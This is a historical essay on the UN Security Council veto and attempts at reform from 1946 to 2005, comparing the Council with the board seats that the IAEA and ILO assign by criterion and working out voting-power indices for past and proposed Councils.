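The Commission adopted its first report on the afternoon of 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported the result in the *New York Herald Tribune* (*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), and the Australian delegation cabled the same figures home that evening (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946). The report included the ban on vetoes. The Netherlands had suggested voting on the ban separately but did not press the idea.

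The timeline by van der Merwe and Hadshar therefore wrongly records that a Soviet veto defeated the plan that day. Nobody voted against the report, and no state had a veto in the Commission. The Commission adopted recommendations to the Security Council, which asked it for further work in March 1947. A second report followed that September, and a third, in May 1948, recorded a deadlock.

On 22 June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a United States resolution to approve the main findings and proposals of the three reports as the basis for a system of control. Nine members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records that the Ukrainian delegate, Manuilsky, compared the Americans to Chicago butchers who respond to a ban on slaughtering cattle by demanding controls on the ore used to make their knives.

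The United States had expected to lose the vote. Its instructions to its delegate, *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), described Soviet approval as unlikely and listed drawing the world's attention to the Soviet refusal as one aim of the debate. They also provided for a second, very short resolution that would send the reports to the General Assembly. The delegate was to call this resolution procedural, so that the veto would not apply, and to try to avoid a double veto on the classification. Canada ended up proposing the resolution, and the Council adopted it by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. The Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November by 40 votes to 6.

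The 1948 veto blocked a resolution of approval. There was no treaty for it to block, because the Commission had never finished drafting one. Even if the Council had no veto, the Soviet Union could have declined to join a treaty.

### How much the veto clause mattered

Kihss was too hopeful in calling the veto over punishments the only major point on which the Commission's members differed. The Australian cable, sent the same day, lists two other Soviet objections: the report did not place the control system within the Security Council's system, and it did not make the prohibition of atomic weapons the first step.

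The dispute over whether disarmament or control should come first was harder to settle. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before control began, but the United States would do so only once control worked. Truman had written to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until other countries were unable to arm. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the talks Wu uses, considers the question of when to eliminate the bombs perhaps the deepest division between the two sides. The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign managers and surveyors, and Wu thinks the Soviet Union feared they would reveal its weaknesses to its enemies.

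It is also unclear whether either government wanted a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and that the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946.

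The clause probably made the negotiations worse without deciding their outcome. Bechhoefer argues that it allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the Charter when its real objection was to the system of control. He also thinks the Americans should have asked what Gromyko meant by "appropriate cases", since the powers of an inspectorate were a much less sensitive subject than the veto. But without the clause, the two governments would still have disagreed about the bombs and the foreign managers. The American monopoly on which the plan rested ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, which Truman announced in September 1949.

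### A board chosen by technical rank

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in December 1953. It became the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is the model for several proposals for an international AI agency. The agency promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. It owns no national reactors and cannot use force to punish anyone. States approved its Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. Entry into force required eighteen ratifications, including those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so no single power could block the agency's creation.

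A Board of Governors takes most of the agency's decisions. Under Article VI of the Statute, each governor has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides most questions, though the budget needs two thirds. No state has a veto, but the leading states get seats without having to win an election.

The original Article VI gave seats on the 23-member Board to the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", such as uranium. It also gave one to the most advanced member in each region that those five did not cover. These were seats by criterion, meaning that the treaty set a test and left the names to be filled in later. The first five were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which matched the Charter's list of permanent members except that Canada replaced China. Brazil, India,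 South Africa, Australia and Japan held the regional seats. The other seats went to uranium producers, a supplier of technical assistance and ten states elected by the General Conference, in which every member has a vote.

The outgoing Board designates the most advanced members every year, usually in June, and they serve from one General Conference to the next. The Board can designate the same state any number of times. Elected governors serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. The Statute does not define "most advanced" or name anyone outside the Board to measure it, so the states that already have seats decide which states qualify.

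### How far the membership has changed

In practice, the original five leading states have all kept their places on the Board, and most newcomers have joined through enlargement. An amendment that took effect in 1973 raised the number of top places from five to nine, which made room for states such as West Germany and Italy. Another, in force since 1989, raised it to ten after China joined the agency. The Board now has 35 members, 13 of them designated. Besides the original five, the designated members regularly include Australia, China, Germany, India, Japan and South Africa. Argentina and Brazil take turns in the Latin American place, and several Western European states share another.

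In the one clear removal, in 1977, the Board designated Egypt for the African seat instead of South Africa, for reasons that had little to do with technology. South Africa had by far the more advanced nuclear industry but was isolated because of apartheid, and it regained the seat after apartheid ended. Because the Board made its designations every year, it could drop a state without amending the Statute. The Security Council has no such way to drop a permanent member. The case also showed that a majority can decide on other grounds when the test of technical rank is undefined.

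The Board has been slower to recognise changes in the nuclear industry. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023 and was still on the Board in 2025. South Korea, with more than twenty reactors, has had to rely on election. A yearly review keeps the list up to date only if the reviewers are willing to remove a state already on it, which is harder than adding a seat.

Because no member of the Board has a veto, the Board was able to find Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against. Either country could have defeated the resolution on the Security Council. But the Board can't impose the kind of punishment that Baruch had in mind. It can withdraw the agency's help and must report a breach to the Security Council, where any compulsory sanctions are subject to the veto. This arrangement, with a veto over enforcement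 but not over inspection, is close to what Gromyko had been willing to accept in December 1946.

Amending the Statute takes two thirds of those voting in the General Conference and acceptance by two thirds of all members. The Statute gives no named state a veto over amendments, but an amendment that the Conference approved in 1999 has still not taken effect. It would enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. By 2025 well under half of the membership had accepted it. It also requires the Board and the Conference to agree, each by a 90% majority, on a list that assigns every member to a region, and Israel's placement in the Middle East region is disputed.

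### Seats for industrial importance

The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919 to set labour standards, has allocated seats by criterion for longer than the atomic agency. Its Governing Body includes representatives of governments, employers and workers, and the original constitution reserved eight of the twelve government seats for the members "of chief industrial importance". India protested at its omission from the first list and obtained a seat in 1922. When the United States and the Soviet Union joined in 1934, they displaced Belgium and Canada from the industrial seats. New powers have rarely displaced old ones in this way at the atomic agency.

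Ten of the 28 government seats are now reserved in this way. Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold them but have no veto. The Governing Body decides which states qualify, but an impartial committee must consider the question first, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the organisation's full conference. These safeguards are better than the atomic agency's, though the list has hardly changed for decades.

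In 1986 the conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the industrial seats and distribute almost all of the government places by region. It needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including five of the ten that hold industrial seats. No single holder can block the amendment, but six can by not ratifying it. By 2025 about two thirds of the members had ratified it, but too few of the ten had, so the industrial seats remain.

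## The changes of 1965, 1971 and 1991: what moved and what did not

### The review conference that never met

The states that failed to limit the veto at San Francisco could look forward to 1955, when Article 109(3) of the Charter would put a proposal for a review conference on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth session. Calling the conference that year would take a simple majority of the Assembly, instead of the two thirds required in other years, and the votes of any seven of the Council's eleven members.

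Few governments wanted to use this chance. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for the American delegation to that session, reported no strong demand for a conference from any substantial number of states. The Soviet bloc opposed the idea. Outside the bloc, Britain and France most strongly opposed deciding on a conference that year. The United States wanted the Assembly to agree to a conference in principle and leave the date open. It did not want one before 1957, because 1956 was an election year.

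Even with the easier rule for calling a conference, governments had little interest in one, mainly because all five permanent members would still have to ratify whatever it proposed. Governments expected the Soviet Union to refuse any change to the veto. Poorer and anti-colonial states wanted amendments on economic and colonial questions, but the State Department thought other permanent members would refuse to ratify those. Many governments also blamed the UN's weakness on its members' policies rather than its Charter, and some feared that a conference would increase tension.

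The Assembly largely followed the American plan. It decided in principle to hold a conference, and it set up a committee of all the member states to arrange it. In August 1963 the committee reported that international circumstances were still not right. That December the Indonesian delegate, Palar, told the Assembly that the conference was eight years overdue, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963). He blamed the delay largely on the quarrel over which government should represent China, and on the Soviet position that no amendment was lawful while Beijing was absent. Palar suggested a conference only for discussion, since Article 109 does not require a conference to recommend amendments. He hoped that the publicity would put pressure on governments before a second conference took decisions. The Assembly only kept the committee going. The conference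 has never met, although campaigners are again calling for one.

The Assembly adopted the first two amendments in the Charter's history, but later in the same meeting Palar complained that the Charter had remained "as static as if no provision for its revision had ever been included".

### Four more elected seats

Palar also pointed out that the demands had changed. When the Assembly first discussed revising the Charter, in the early 1950s, members were mostly concerned about the veto. As new members joined, the concern shifted to the number of elected seats, which the permanent members could increase without giving up any power.

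President Lyndon Johnson (1965) reported in his *Special Message to the Senate on Amendments to the United Nations Charter* that the UN had grown from 51 members in 1945 to 114 by 1965, and that the number of African and Asian members had risen from 13 to 61. The Council still had six elected seats. Africa and Asia held two, Latin America two and Western Europe one, while Asia and Eastern Europe shared the sixth.

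On 17 December 1963 the Assembly adopted resolution 1991 (XVIII). The UK Foreign Office's *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* (1966) reprints the text, which calls the Council's composition "inequitable and unbalanced". The resolution proposed to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and to raise the required majority from seven votes to nine. Africa and Asia would have five of the ten elected seats, Latin America two, Western Europe and others two, and Eastern Europe one. This regional division is in the resolution but not in the amended Charter, so changing it would not require another amendment.

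The Assembly adopted the resolution by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. Only one of the five permanent members voted for it.

| Permanent member | Vote in December 1963 | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| China (the government in Taipei) | For | By 31 August 1965 |
| Soviet Union | Against | Before April 1965, the first of the five |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June 1965 |
| France | Against | 24 August 1965 |
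| United States | Abstained | 31 August 1965 |

The Soviet delegate, Fedorenko, said his government favoured more seats for Africa and Asia. But he objected that the communist government in Beijing was the lawful permanent member for China, so no amendment was valid without its consent. He added that Beijing had told the Soviet ambassador it would rather redistribute the existing seats. The Albanian delegate, whose government sided with China against the Soviet Union, then read out a Chinese news report accusing Fedorenko of distorting China's position. According to the report, China had said only that it would make no commitments while outside the UN. The Indonesian delegate quoted a Chinese letter of September 1963, which called the size of the Council and China's representation "two matters of an entirely different nature".

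Another reason France gave for its opposition was that a decision without unanimous support would not bring enlargement any closer. The French delegate Seydoux and Fedorenko both asked the Assembly to postpone the vote. The Ethiopian delegate refused, saying that the African states had negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted at least to register their position. The delegate of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, argued that the Assembly should vote first and negotiate with the permanent members about ratification afterwards.

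This plan worked in a little over twenty months. The Soviet government probably moved first because of its rivalry with China. It had justified its vote by appealing to Beijing's rights, while Beijing publicly accused Moscow of using China as an excuse to obstruct African and Asian states. Beijing also announced that it would not object to enlargement, even if this happened before it obtained its own seat. The Soviet mission cited this announcement in October 1965, when it protested against Taipei's ratification but did not claim that the amendments were invalid.

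Johnson told the Senate that the United States had abstained to keep its freedom of action while it studied the proposals. He recommended ratification partly because the amendments "fully protect the basic interests of the Permanent Members" and kept the veto. The permanent members had little to lose by ratifying, while refusing would have offended more than half of the UN's members. Once the Soviet Union had approved, a Western government that refused would also have taken the blame alone.

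In the resolution, the Assembly had asked states to ratify by 1 September 1965. The United States deposited its ratification the day before, and the amendments took effect with 93 ratifications, well above the 76 required. A permanent member's vote against the amendments in the Assembly had therefore not meant that it would refuse to ratify them. But the amendments required none of the five to share or surrender a veto, so they are weak evidence of how the five would respond to one that did.

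### What the enlargement did to voting power

The Shapley–Shubik index, the share of all orders in which a member is pivotal, can be worked out for the old Council in the same way as for the present one. An elected member of the old Council was pivotal only if it arrived seventh, after all five permanent members and exactly one of the other five elected members. The six earlier arrivals could come in 6! orders and the four later ones in 4!, out of 11! orders in all. Its index was therefore

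5 × 6! × 4! ÷ 11! = 1/462, or about 0.22%.

The six elected members together had 6/462, which is 1/77. The permanent members shared the remaining 76/77 equally, so each had 76/385.

| | Eleven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 7 | 9 |
| Elected members needed if all five permanent members agree | 2 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Index of each permanent member | 76/385 (19.7%) | 421/2145 (19.6%) |
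| Index of the five together | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Index of each elected member | 1/462 (0.22%) | 4/2145 (0.19%) |
| Voting patterns that pass a proposal | 57 of 2,048 (2.8%) | 848 of 32,768 (2.6%) |

By this measure, the permanent members lost almost no power. The elected members' combined share rose from 1.3% to 1.9%, but ten states now divided it instead of six. Each elected member's power therefore fell slightly, and a permanent member went from having about 91 times as much power as an elected member to about 105 times as much.

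The elected members gained more under the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning combinations that a member could turn into losing ones. Their combined share of voting power rose from 9.5% to 16.5%, while that of the five permanent members fell from 90.5% to 83.5%. The enlargement gave more states a turn on the Council, but each elected member's share rose only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

The 1965 enlargement did make it possible for the elected members to carry a vote without the support of any permanent member, which neither index measures. The six elected members could not reach the old majority of seven on their own. The ten elected members can reach nine, so they can decide a procedural question even if all five permanent members oppose them, and a substantive one if none of the five votes no.

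Calling a review conference under Article 109 still took only seven Council votes after the amendments of 1963 had raised the number for other decisions to nine. The Assembly adopted a correction in December 1965. The US Senate approved it by 84 votes to none in May 1967, according to *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 80* in the congressional vote database Voteview. Although the correction changed only one number, it did not take effect until June 1968, two and a half years after its adoption. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists one later amendment, which enlarged the Economic and Social Council in 1973. No amendment has changed the permanent seats or the veto.

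### China's seat in 1971

The Republic of China was a founding member of the UN. In 1949 the communists won the Chinese civil war and proclaimed the People's Republic in Beijing. The Republic of China's government, led by Chiang Kai-shek, withdrew to Taiwan but kept China's seat and veto until 1971.

By autumn 1971, the main proposals before the General Assembly all gave the permanent seat to the People's Republic of China. The UN yearbook chapter *Political and security questions* describes the rival drafts. The United States and 18 other states recommended that the People's Republic take the permanent seat and that the Republic of China keep a seat in the Assembly. Albania and 22 other states wanted to restore all of China's rights to the People's Republic and immediately expel "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek". The People's Republic had already said it would have nothing to do with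 the UN if both governments were represented there.

The United States also tried to raise the number of votes the Albanian draft would need. Under Article 18 of the Charter, the Assembly decides "important questions", including the expulsion of a member, by two thirds of those voting. The United States and 21 other states moved that any proposal to deprive the Republic of China of representation was an important question. On 25 October the Assembly rejected this motion by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. It then decided, by 61 to 51 with 16 abstentions, not to vote separately on the expulsion clause. The delegation from Taipei announced that it would take no further part and left the hall, as the Australian delegation reported in DFAT's *Cablegram to Canberra* (1971). The Assembly then adopted the Albanian draft as resolution 2758, by 76 to 35 with 17 abstentions.

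The resolution won 76 of 111 votes, slightly more than the two-thirds majority that the American motion would have required. The motion's failure may still have mattered, because some states might have voted differently on the resolution if the motion had passed. Tunisia, for example, withdrew its compromise proposals after the motion failed and said it would support the Albanian draft.

The legal argument was about whether the Assembly was expelling a member or deciding who represented one. Expulsion requires a recommendation from the Security Council, which the government in Taipei could have vetoed. A choice between two governments of the same state needs no such recommendation. Algeria's delegate argued that nobody had ever claimed there were two Chinese states, so China would remain a member and the Assembly would only be removing the representatives of a "dissident minority régime".

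The delegate from Taipei replied that his government was the same one that had helped found the UN, with no break in its institutions, and that the Charter allows expulsion only for persistent violations. In a Council debate in February, he had pointed out that Article 23 names the Republic of China as a permanent member. That argument was weak, because Article 23 gives the seat to a state, and Taipei itself claimed to be the government of all China. The United States made a stronger objection, that Taiwan had a working government and the resolution would leave its people with no representatives of their own.

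The sponsors worded the resolution to fit their legal position. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (1971) recognises that the People's Republic "is one of the five permanent members". The Assembly voted down a Saudi proposal to replace "is" with "should assume its seat as". The word "is" implies that Beijing already had the right to the seat, so the Charter did not need amending. Taken literally, this raises a doubt about the 1965 enlargement, because Taipei had supplied China's ratification. In practice, Beijing has taken part in the enlarged Council since November 1971.

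The United States had argued that the Assembly was the right place to settle the matter. When Somalia challenged Taipei's credentials in the Council in February 1971, the American delegate answered that the question concerned every member of the UN, and cited a 1950 resolution recommending that the Assembly consider such disputes. But the United States had one vote and no veto in the Assembly, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union all spoke against its position in the October debate.

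### Russia's letter of December 1991

In 1991 the Soviet Union, a permanent member, broke up. *A UN Dilemma*, in *The Christian Science Monitor*, warned that October that the Charter gave the seat to the Soviet Union as a federal union, and that a complete breakup would raise serious legal questions. UN lawyers had little wish to decide them, and advised in a December 1991 memorandum, quoted by Inter Press Service (2022), that the UN would have to "proceed from whatever arrangements are made internally" by the Soviet republics.

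On 21 December 1991, the leaders of the republics met in Alma-Ata, Kazakhstan, and declared their support for Russia taking over the Soviet Union's UN membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. Three days later, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership in the Council and all other UN bodies, with the support of the eleven countries of the new Commonwealth of Independent States, according to *Russian Federation*, a page in the United Nations' list of members. The other Council members accepted Russia as the obvious heir without a debate, according to the American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union's permanent seat end up in the hands*.

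Russia's legal right to the seat depended on the claim that it was continuing the Soviet Union's membership. A state that loses territory, even a great deal of it, remains the same state and keeps its treaties and memberships. Russia had about three quarters of the Soviet Union's land and half its people. A new state would have had to apply for admission to the UN, and it could have obtained a permanent seat only through a Charter amendment. Czechoslovakia gave up its membership when it dissolved a year later, and both of its successors applied as new members.

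Ukraine has challenged Russia's seat since the invasion of 2022. European Pravda's *What Should Ukraine Do to Remove Russia from UN* (2022) argues that the decision of 21 December 1991 was legally void and that Russia never went through the admission procedure. The legal scholar Thomas Grant argues that Russia's succession was a political choice, and that other states could now choose differently. Opinio Juris' *No, Russia Can (Still) Not be Removed From the UN Security Council* (2023), a reply to Grant, concedes that states made a choice in 1991 but argues that letting Russia continue the Soviet position was the only reasonable one in the legal and political circumstances.

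The critics are right that the procedure was minimal, since neither the Council nor the Assembly voted on transferring the veto. But Ukraine was one of the eleven countries that supported the transfer, and other governments went on to treat Russia as a permanent member for three decades. The 1971 precedent also supports the critics less than it seems to, because the Assembly then had another government of the same state ready to take the seat. No rival government claims to represent Russia, so a similar vote would leave the seat empty and only four vetoes in use.

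### Why the Charter still names the former holders

The amended Article 23 (United Nations, 1966) raised the number of Council members from eleven to fifteen and the number of non-permanent members from six to ten. It repeated the list of permanent members word for word, so the Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union. Correcting the names would take another amendment, which no government needs as long as the others accept who holds each seat.

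Five states held the veto before and after each of these changes. In 1971 a majority of the Assembly was enough to give China's veto to another government despite American opposition, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet veto without a vote. Both transfers were far easier than adding four elected seats in 1965, because they filled seats that the Charter had already created.

Neither the 1971 transfer of China's seat nor the 1991 transfer of the Soviet seat depended on whether the new holder still had the power that had justified the seat in 1945. Article 23 of the UN Charter sets no such test for permanent members, so the only question in 1991 was whether Russia was the same state as the Soviet Union. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, where some Board seats depend on technical rank, the Board would at least have had to consider whether the new holder still qualified at its next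 annual review.

The same rule shuts out states that have become stronger since 1945. Japan and Germany cannot claim to continue a state already on the list, or to be a rival government of one. They can gain permanent seats only through an amendment adding their names to Article 23, and any of the five permanent members can block that amendment by refusing to ratify it.

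## The attempts of 1997 and 2005 to add permanent seats

### Why the question returned

After the Cold War the Security Council agreed more often and took on more work, which made a seat more valuable. The UN had grown from 114 members in 1965 to 185 by the mid-1990s, but the Council still had only ten elected seats. Japan and Germany had become the largest contributors to the UN budget after the United States, and both wanted permanent seats. Brazil, India and several African states also had claims to permanent seats.

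In December 1993 the General Assembly set up a working group, open to every member, to consider enlarging the Council. The group was supposed to reach "general agreement", which the Assembly did not define. Almost five years later, according to a United Nations (1998) press release, its working paper still listed six possible sizes, from 20 members to 26, and left open whether to add permanent seats.

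### The Razali plan of 1997

The group's chairman, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, who was also president of the Assembly, tried to force a decision by presenting a draft resolution on 20 March 1997. The draft, which is in Global Policy Forum's *Razali Reform Paper* (1997), would have enlarged the Council to 24 members and required 15 votes for a decision. It would have added four elected seats and five permanent ones. Three of the permanent seats would have gone to developing states, one each in Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and two to industrialised states, which meant Japan and Germany.

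The new permanent members would have no veto. The draft urged the existing five to use theirs only on enforcement under Chapter VII, and it provided for a review conference after ten years. Razali admitted in his speech, excerpted in the United Nations' *Assembly President Proposes Increase in Security Council Membership to 24* (1997), that the Assembly could not restrict the existing vetoes without an amendment. But he thought that creating more vetoes would "compound an inequity". The new members would be elected, unlike the existing five, whose permanent seats date from 1945.

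Razali proposed that the Assembly first adopt a framework resolution that named no countries, then elect the five new permanent members by a two-thirds vote of all UN members, and a week later vote on the Charter amendments. No candidate could take a seat unless the other four also won theirs. This rule was meant to prevent what diplomats called a "quick fix", in which Japan and Germany won seats but the developing countries did not.

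No single revision of the plan could have met all the objections to it. Italy, which would have fallen behind Germany, said that new permanent seats would serve only a few countries and that it would never accept "third or fourth class status" (United Nations' *Debate Begins on Reform Options* (1997)). South Africa wanted a Council of at least 26 members, with at least two permanent seats for Africa that carried the same powers as the existing ones (United Nations' *Without Consensus Support, Enlargement of Security Council Would Be 'Flawed'* (1997)). The United States would accept no more than 21 members. Razali called that limit "absurd" and complained later in the year, according to IPS, that the Americans had "not moved one inch on the numbers". The plan never came to a vote.

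### How resolution 53/30 raised the bar

Razali's draft did not specify the majority needed to pass the framework resolution, so the Assembly's usual rule for important questions would have applied, requiring two thirds of those voting. If 150 states had voted and the rest had abstained or stayed away, 100 votes could have committed the UN to new permanent seats, although the later amendment would still have needed 124.

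In November 1998 Egypt and 26 other states, including Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and Canada, tried to close this route. Their draft required two thirds of all members to approve any resolution with implications for the Charter. Belgium proposed amendments on behalf of 20 states, among them Germany, Japan and Brazil. Germany objected that the Egyptian text could obstruct causes other than Council reform (United Nations' *Belgium Tables Amendments to Text Said to Clarify Legal Ambiguities* (1998)). In a compromise, both sides withdrew their texts, and the Assembly adopted a one-sentence resolution from its president without a vote (United Nations' *Closing Two and Half Days of Debate on Council Reform* (1998)).

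This was resolution 53/30, whose text is in the United Nations' *Question of equitable representation on and increase in the membership* (1998). The Assembly decided not to adopt "any resolution or decision" on enlarging the Council without the votes of at least two thirds of the Assembly's members. Amendments already needed this majority, and now the preliminary steps did too. Abstentions and absences would have the same effect as votes against from the start, and supporters could no longer use an early vote with a lower threshold to put pressure on doubtful governments.

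### Two models and the African answer

The dispute over the 2003 invasion of Iraq brought the subject back. Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a High-Level Panel to rethink the UN's approach to security, and in December 2004 it offered two ways to enlarge the Council to 24 members. Global Policy Forum's *Excerpt of High Level Panel's Report on Threats, Challenges and Change* (2004) sets them out:

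- Model A added six permanent seats without a veto and three elected seats.
- Model B added no permanent seats. It created eight seats with renewable four-year terms and one ordinary elected seat.

The panel did not specify how many of the 24 votes a decision would need. It recommended that no new member have a veto, and it saw "no practical way" to change the existing vetoes. It also suggested that the Assembly prefer states that ranked among their region's top three contributors of money or peacekeeping troops. This would have gone some way towards awarding the new permanent or longer-term seats by criterion. A review in 2020 would have examined how much the holders of those seats and the original five permanent members had contributed.

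African governments replied with a joint position, the African Union's *The Common African Position on the Proposed Reform of the United Nations* (2005), better known as the Ezulwini Consensus after the valley in Swaziland where ministers drafted it. They asked for at least two permanent seats with a veto and an increase in Africa's elected seats from three to five, and they wanted the African Union to choose who filled them. They opposed the veto in principle but said that as long as it existed, every permanent member should have it "as a matter of common justice" (text reprinted by Global Policy Forum).

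This demand predated 2005. The Point's *No shortcut to UN Security Council reform* traces it to the Harare Declaration, and in the 1998 debate Zimbabwe described an African claim to two rotating permanent seats with the same privileges as the others (United Nations (1998)).

### The three drafts of 2005

Annan wanted a decision before a summit of world leaders that September. In July, three groups submitted rival drafts to the Assembly. The Group of Four submitted *Security Council reform* (United Nations, 2005), and the African Union submitted *Reform of the Security Council* (United Nations, 2005). The United Nations' *'Uniting for Consensus' Group of States Introduces Text on Security Council Reform* summarises the third draft.

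| | Group of Four | African Union | Uniting for Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total seats | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| New permanent seats | 6 | 6 | None |
| New elected seats | 4 | 5 | 10, with re-election possible |
| Veto for new permanent members | Not before a review after 15 years | Yes | Does not arise |
| Votes needed for a Council decision | 14 | Not stated | 15 |
| African seats, old and new | 2 permanent, 4 elected | 2 permanent, 5 elected | 6 elected |
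| Voting patterns that pass a proposal | 2.3% | Under 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Sponsors | 27 | 43 | 12 |

Each draft needed 128 of the Assembly's 191 votes, and the resulting amendment would then have gone to governments for ratification.

The percentages, like the earlier figure of 2.6% for the present Council, treat each vote as a coin toss. Eleven veto holders would all vote yes in only one of the 2,048 possible combinations of their votes, so the African draft would have made action far harder whatever majority it required. The Group of Four's draft would have made little difference, because it lowered the required share of votes from 60% to 56%.

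It would also have made little difference to the distribution of voting power. Without a veto, a new permanent member's vote would count for exactly as much as an elected member's. Either would be pivotal only if it arrived fourteenth, after the five veto holders and eight of the other nineteen members. There are 75,582 ways to choose those eight, so its Shapley–Shubik index would be

75,582 × 13! × 11! ÷ 25!, or about 0.12%.

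Each of the original five would have 19.5%, compared with 19.6% today. Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, likewise told the Assembly that permanent members without a veto would have no way to affect events (United Nations' *General Assembly Opens Debate on 'Group of Four'-Sponsored Draft Resolution*). The index doesn't measure what a state gains from staying on the Council permanently, such as experience and a part in every negotiation.

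Uniting for Consensus opposed making new seats permanent. Canada's ambassador said that new permanent seats would "lock into place forevermore a rigid regime" when nobody knew what the world would need in twenty or forty years (United Nations). The Group of Four's draft provided for only one review. Sweden, though more sympathetic to the Group, wanted regular reviews at which two thirds of the Assembly could replace a new permanent member that failed in its duties.

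Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, called the Group's plan a contest with six winners and 180 losers. That was unfair, since those 180 states would have shared 14 elected seats. That is about 13 states per seat, compared with almost 19 under the existing rules. But his own group's draft would have lowered that to about nine.

### Why the Group of Four and the African Union did not combine

The Group of Four and the African Union wanted almost the same Council. Their drafts differed on one elected seat, the veto, and whether the Assembly or the African Union would choose the African members. The Group of Four needed the African Union's 53 votes. Without them, 138 states remained, and if the twelve sponsors of Uniting for Consensus voted no, the Group could get at most 126 votes, too few to adopt its draft.

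Leopold (2005), in *Africa Throws UN Council Expansion into a Muddle*, reports that the Group of Four had already dropped its claim to a veto after too many governments objected, and had asked instead for the question to be decided in fifteen years. In early July an African Union summit in Sirte, Libya, insisted on an immediate veto. At talks in New York on 17 July, Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, ruled out any compromise on that point (RFE/RL, 2005).

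The ministers met again in London on 25 July. *Nations Divided Over U.N. Security Council* (Gardiner, 2005) reported that they had failed to agree, but *G-4 remains focussed on the African Union* (Varadarajan, 2005) cited Indian officials who said that twelve hours of talks had ended in a deal. The African side would drop its demand for an immediate veto, and the Council would have a 26th seat that Africa would share in rotation with Asia and Latin America. Both reports were partly right, because Nigeria, which chaired the African Union, accepted the terms, while Egypt, Algeria, Libya and Kenya resisted them. In any case, only a summit could change the common position.

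That summit met in Addis Ababa on 4 August. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, urged the others to negotiate "unless our objective is to prevent any decision", and warned that Africa would lose most from a failure. The Mail & Guardian's *African refusal to drop veto demand seen as setback* (2005) names nine states that would not give up the veto: Algeria, Burkina Faso, Egypt, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Sudan, Uganda and Zambia. Because the African Union works by consensus, their refusal was enough to keep the Sirte position in place. Press reports that 46 of the union's 53 members endorsed that position probably overstate the agreement, since the Mail & Guardian gave 46 as the number of members at the meeting.

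Participants explained the refusal in different ways. Zimbabwe's ambassador to the UN said he wanted the veto abolished, but that Africa should have it as long as other states did. Japan's ambassador to Nigeria, who had lobbied at the summit, blamed emotional speeches about colonialism. He also told American diplomats that several African ambassadors had recoiled at the thought of a Nigerian veto, and that one had asked why a country that could not keep its electricity on should have a veto. His account, in US Embassy Abuja's *What Went Wrong Between the AU and the G-4?* (2005), is partly second-hand, and he was disappointed by the outcome.

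Another theory is that some governments demanded the veto because they expected it to block the plan. *Africa Fails to Break Deadlock Over UN Reform* (Onuah 2005) reported that African ministers had failed in June to agree on which two states would get the seats. *Pros and Cons of Security Council Reform* (Lund 2010) reports speculation that a state with no chance of a seat could insist on the veto to keep Nigeria and South Africa out while appearing loyal to African unity. This fits Mali or Zambia better than Egypt, which was a leading candidate. The demand also predates the 2005 bargaining by years, so it was not merely a tactic to block the plan. Rivalry may better explain why some governments would not compromise on a principle that most of them held.

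### What the United States and China did

On 16 June 2005 the United States proposed a Council of 19 or 20 members, with "two or so" new permanent ones, and named only Japan as its choice. Oda, in *U.S. Deals Fatal Blow to Japan*, predicted that this would divide Japan from its three partners. In the July debate the American delegate opposed putting any plan to a vote, even one based on American ideas, and reminded the General Assembly that the US Senate would have to approve any amendment to the Charter (United Nations' *Twenty-eight more speakers state their positions in General Assembly debate*).

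China objected mainly to a permanent seat for Japan. In June its ambassador, Wang Guangya, called the Group of Four's proposal dangerous (AsiaNews, *China says no to UN Security Council draft enlargement*, 2005). On 2 August he met the new American ambassador, John Bolton, and they agreed to work against the proposal. Wang said the aim was "to make sure they do not have sufficient votes", and that the two governments would lobby separately because they had "different friends in different parts of the world" (Lederer, *US and China Unite to Block G4 Plan*, 2005).

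The other permanent members were also divided. France sponsored the Group of Four's draft and Britain promised to vote for it, though neither wanted new vetoes. Russia said it could support any reasonable option that had wide agreement, but would not accept one that weakened the status of the existing permanent members.

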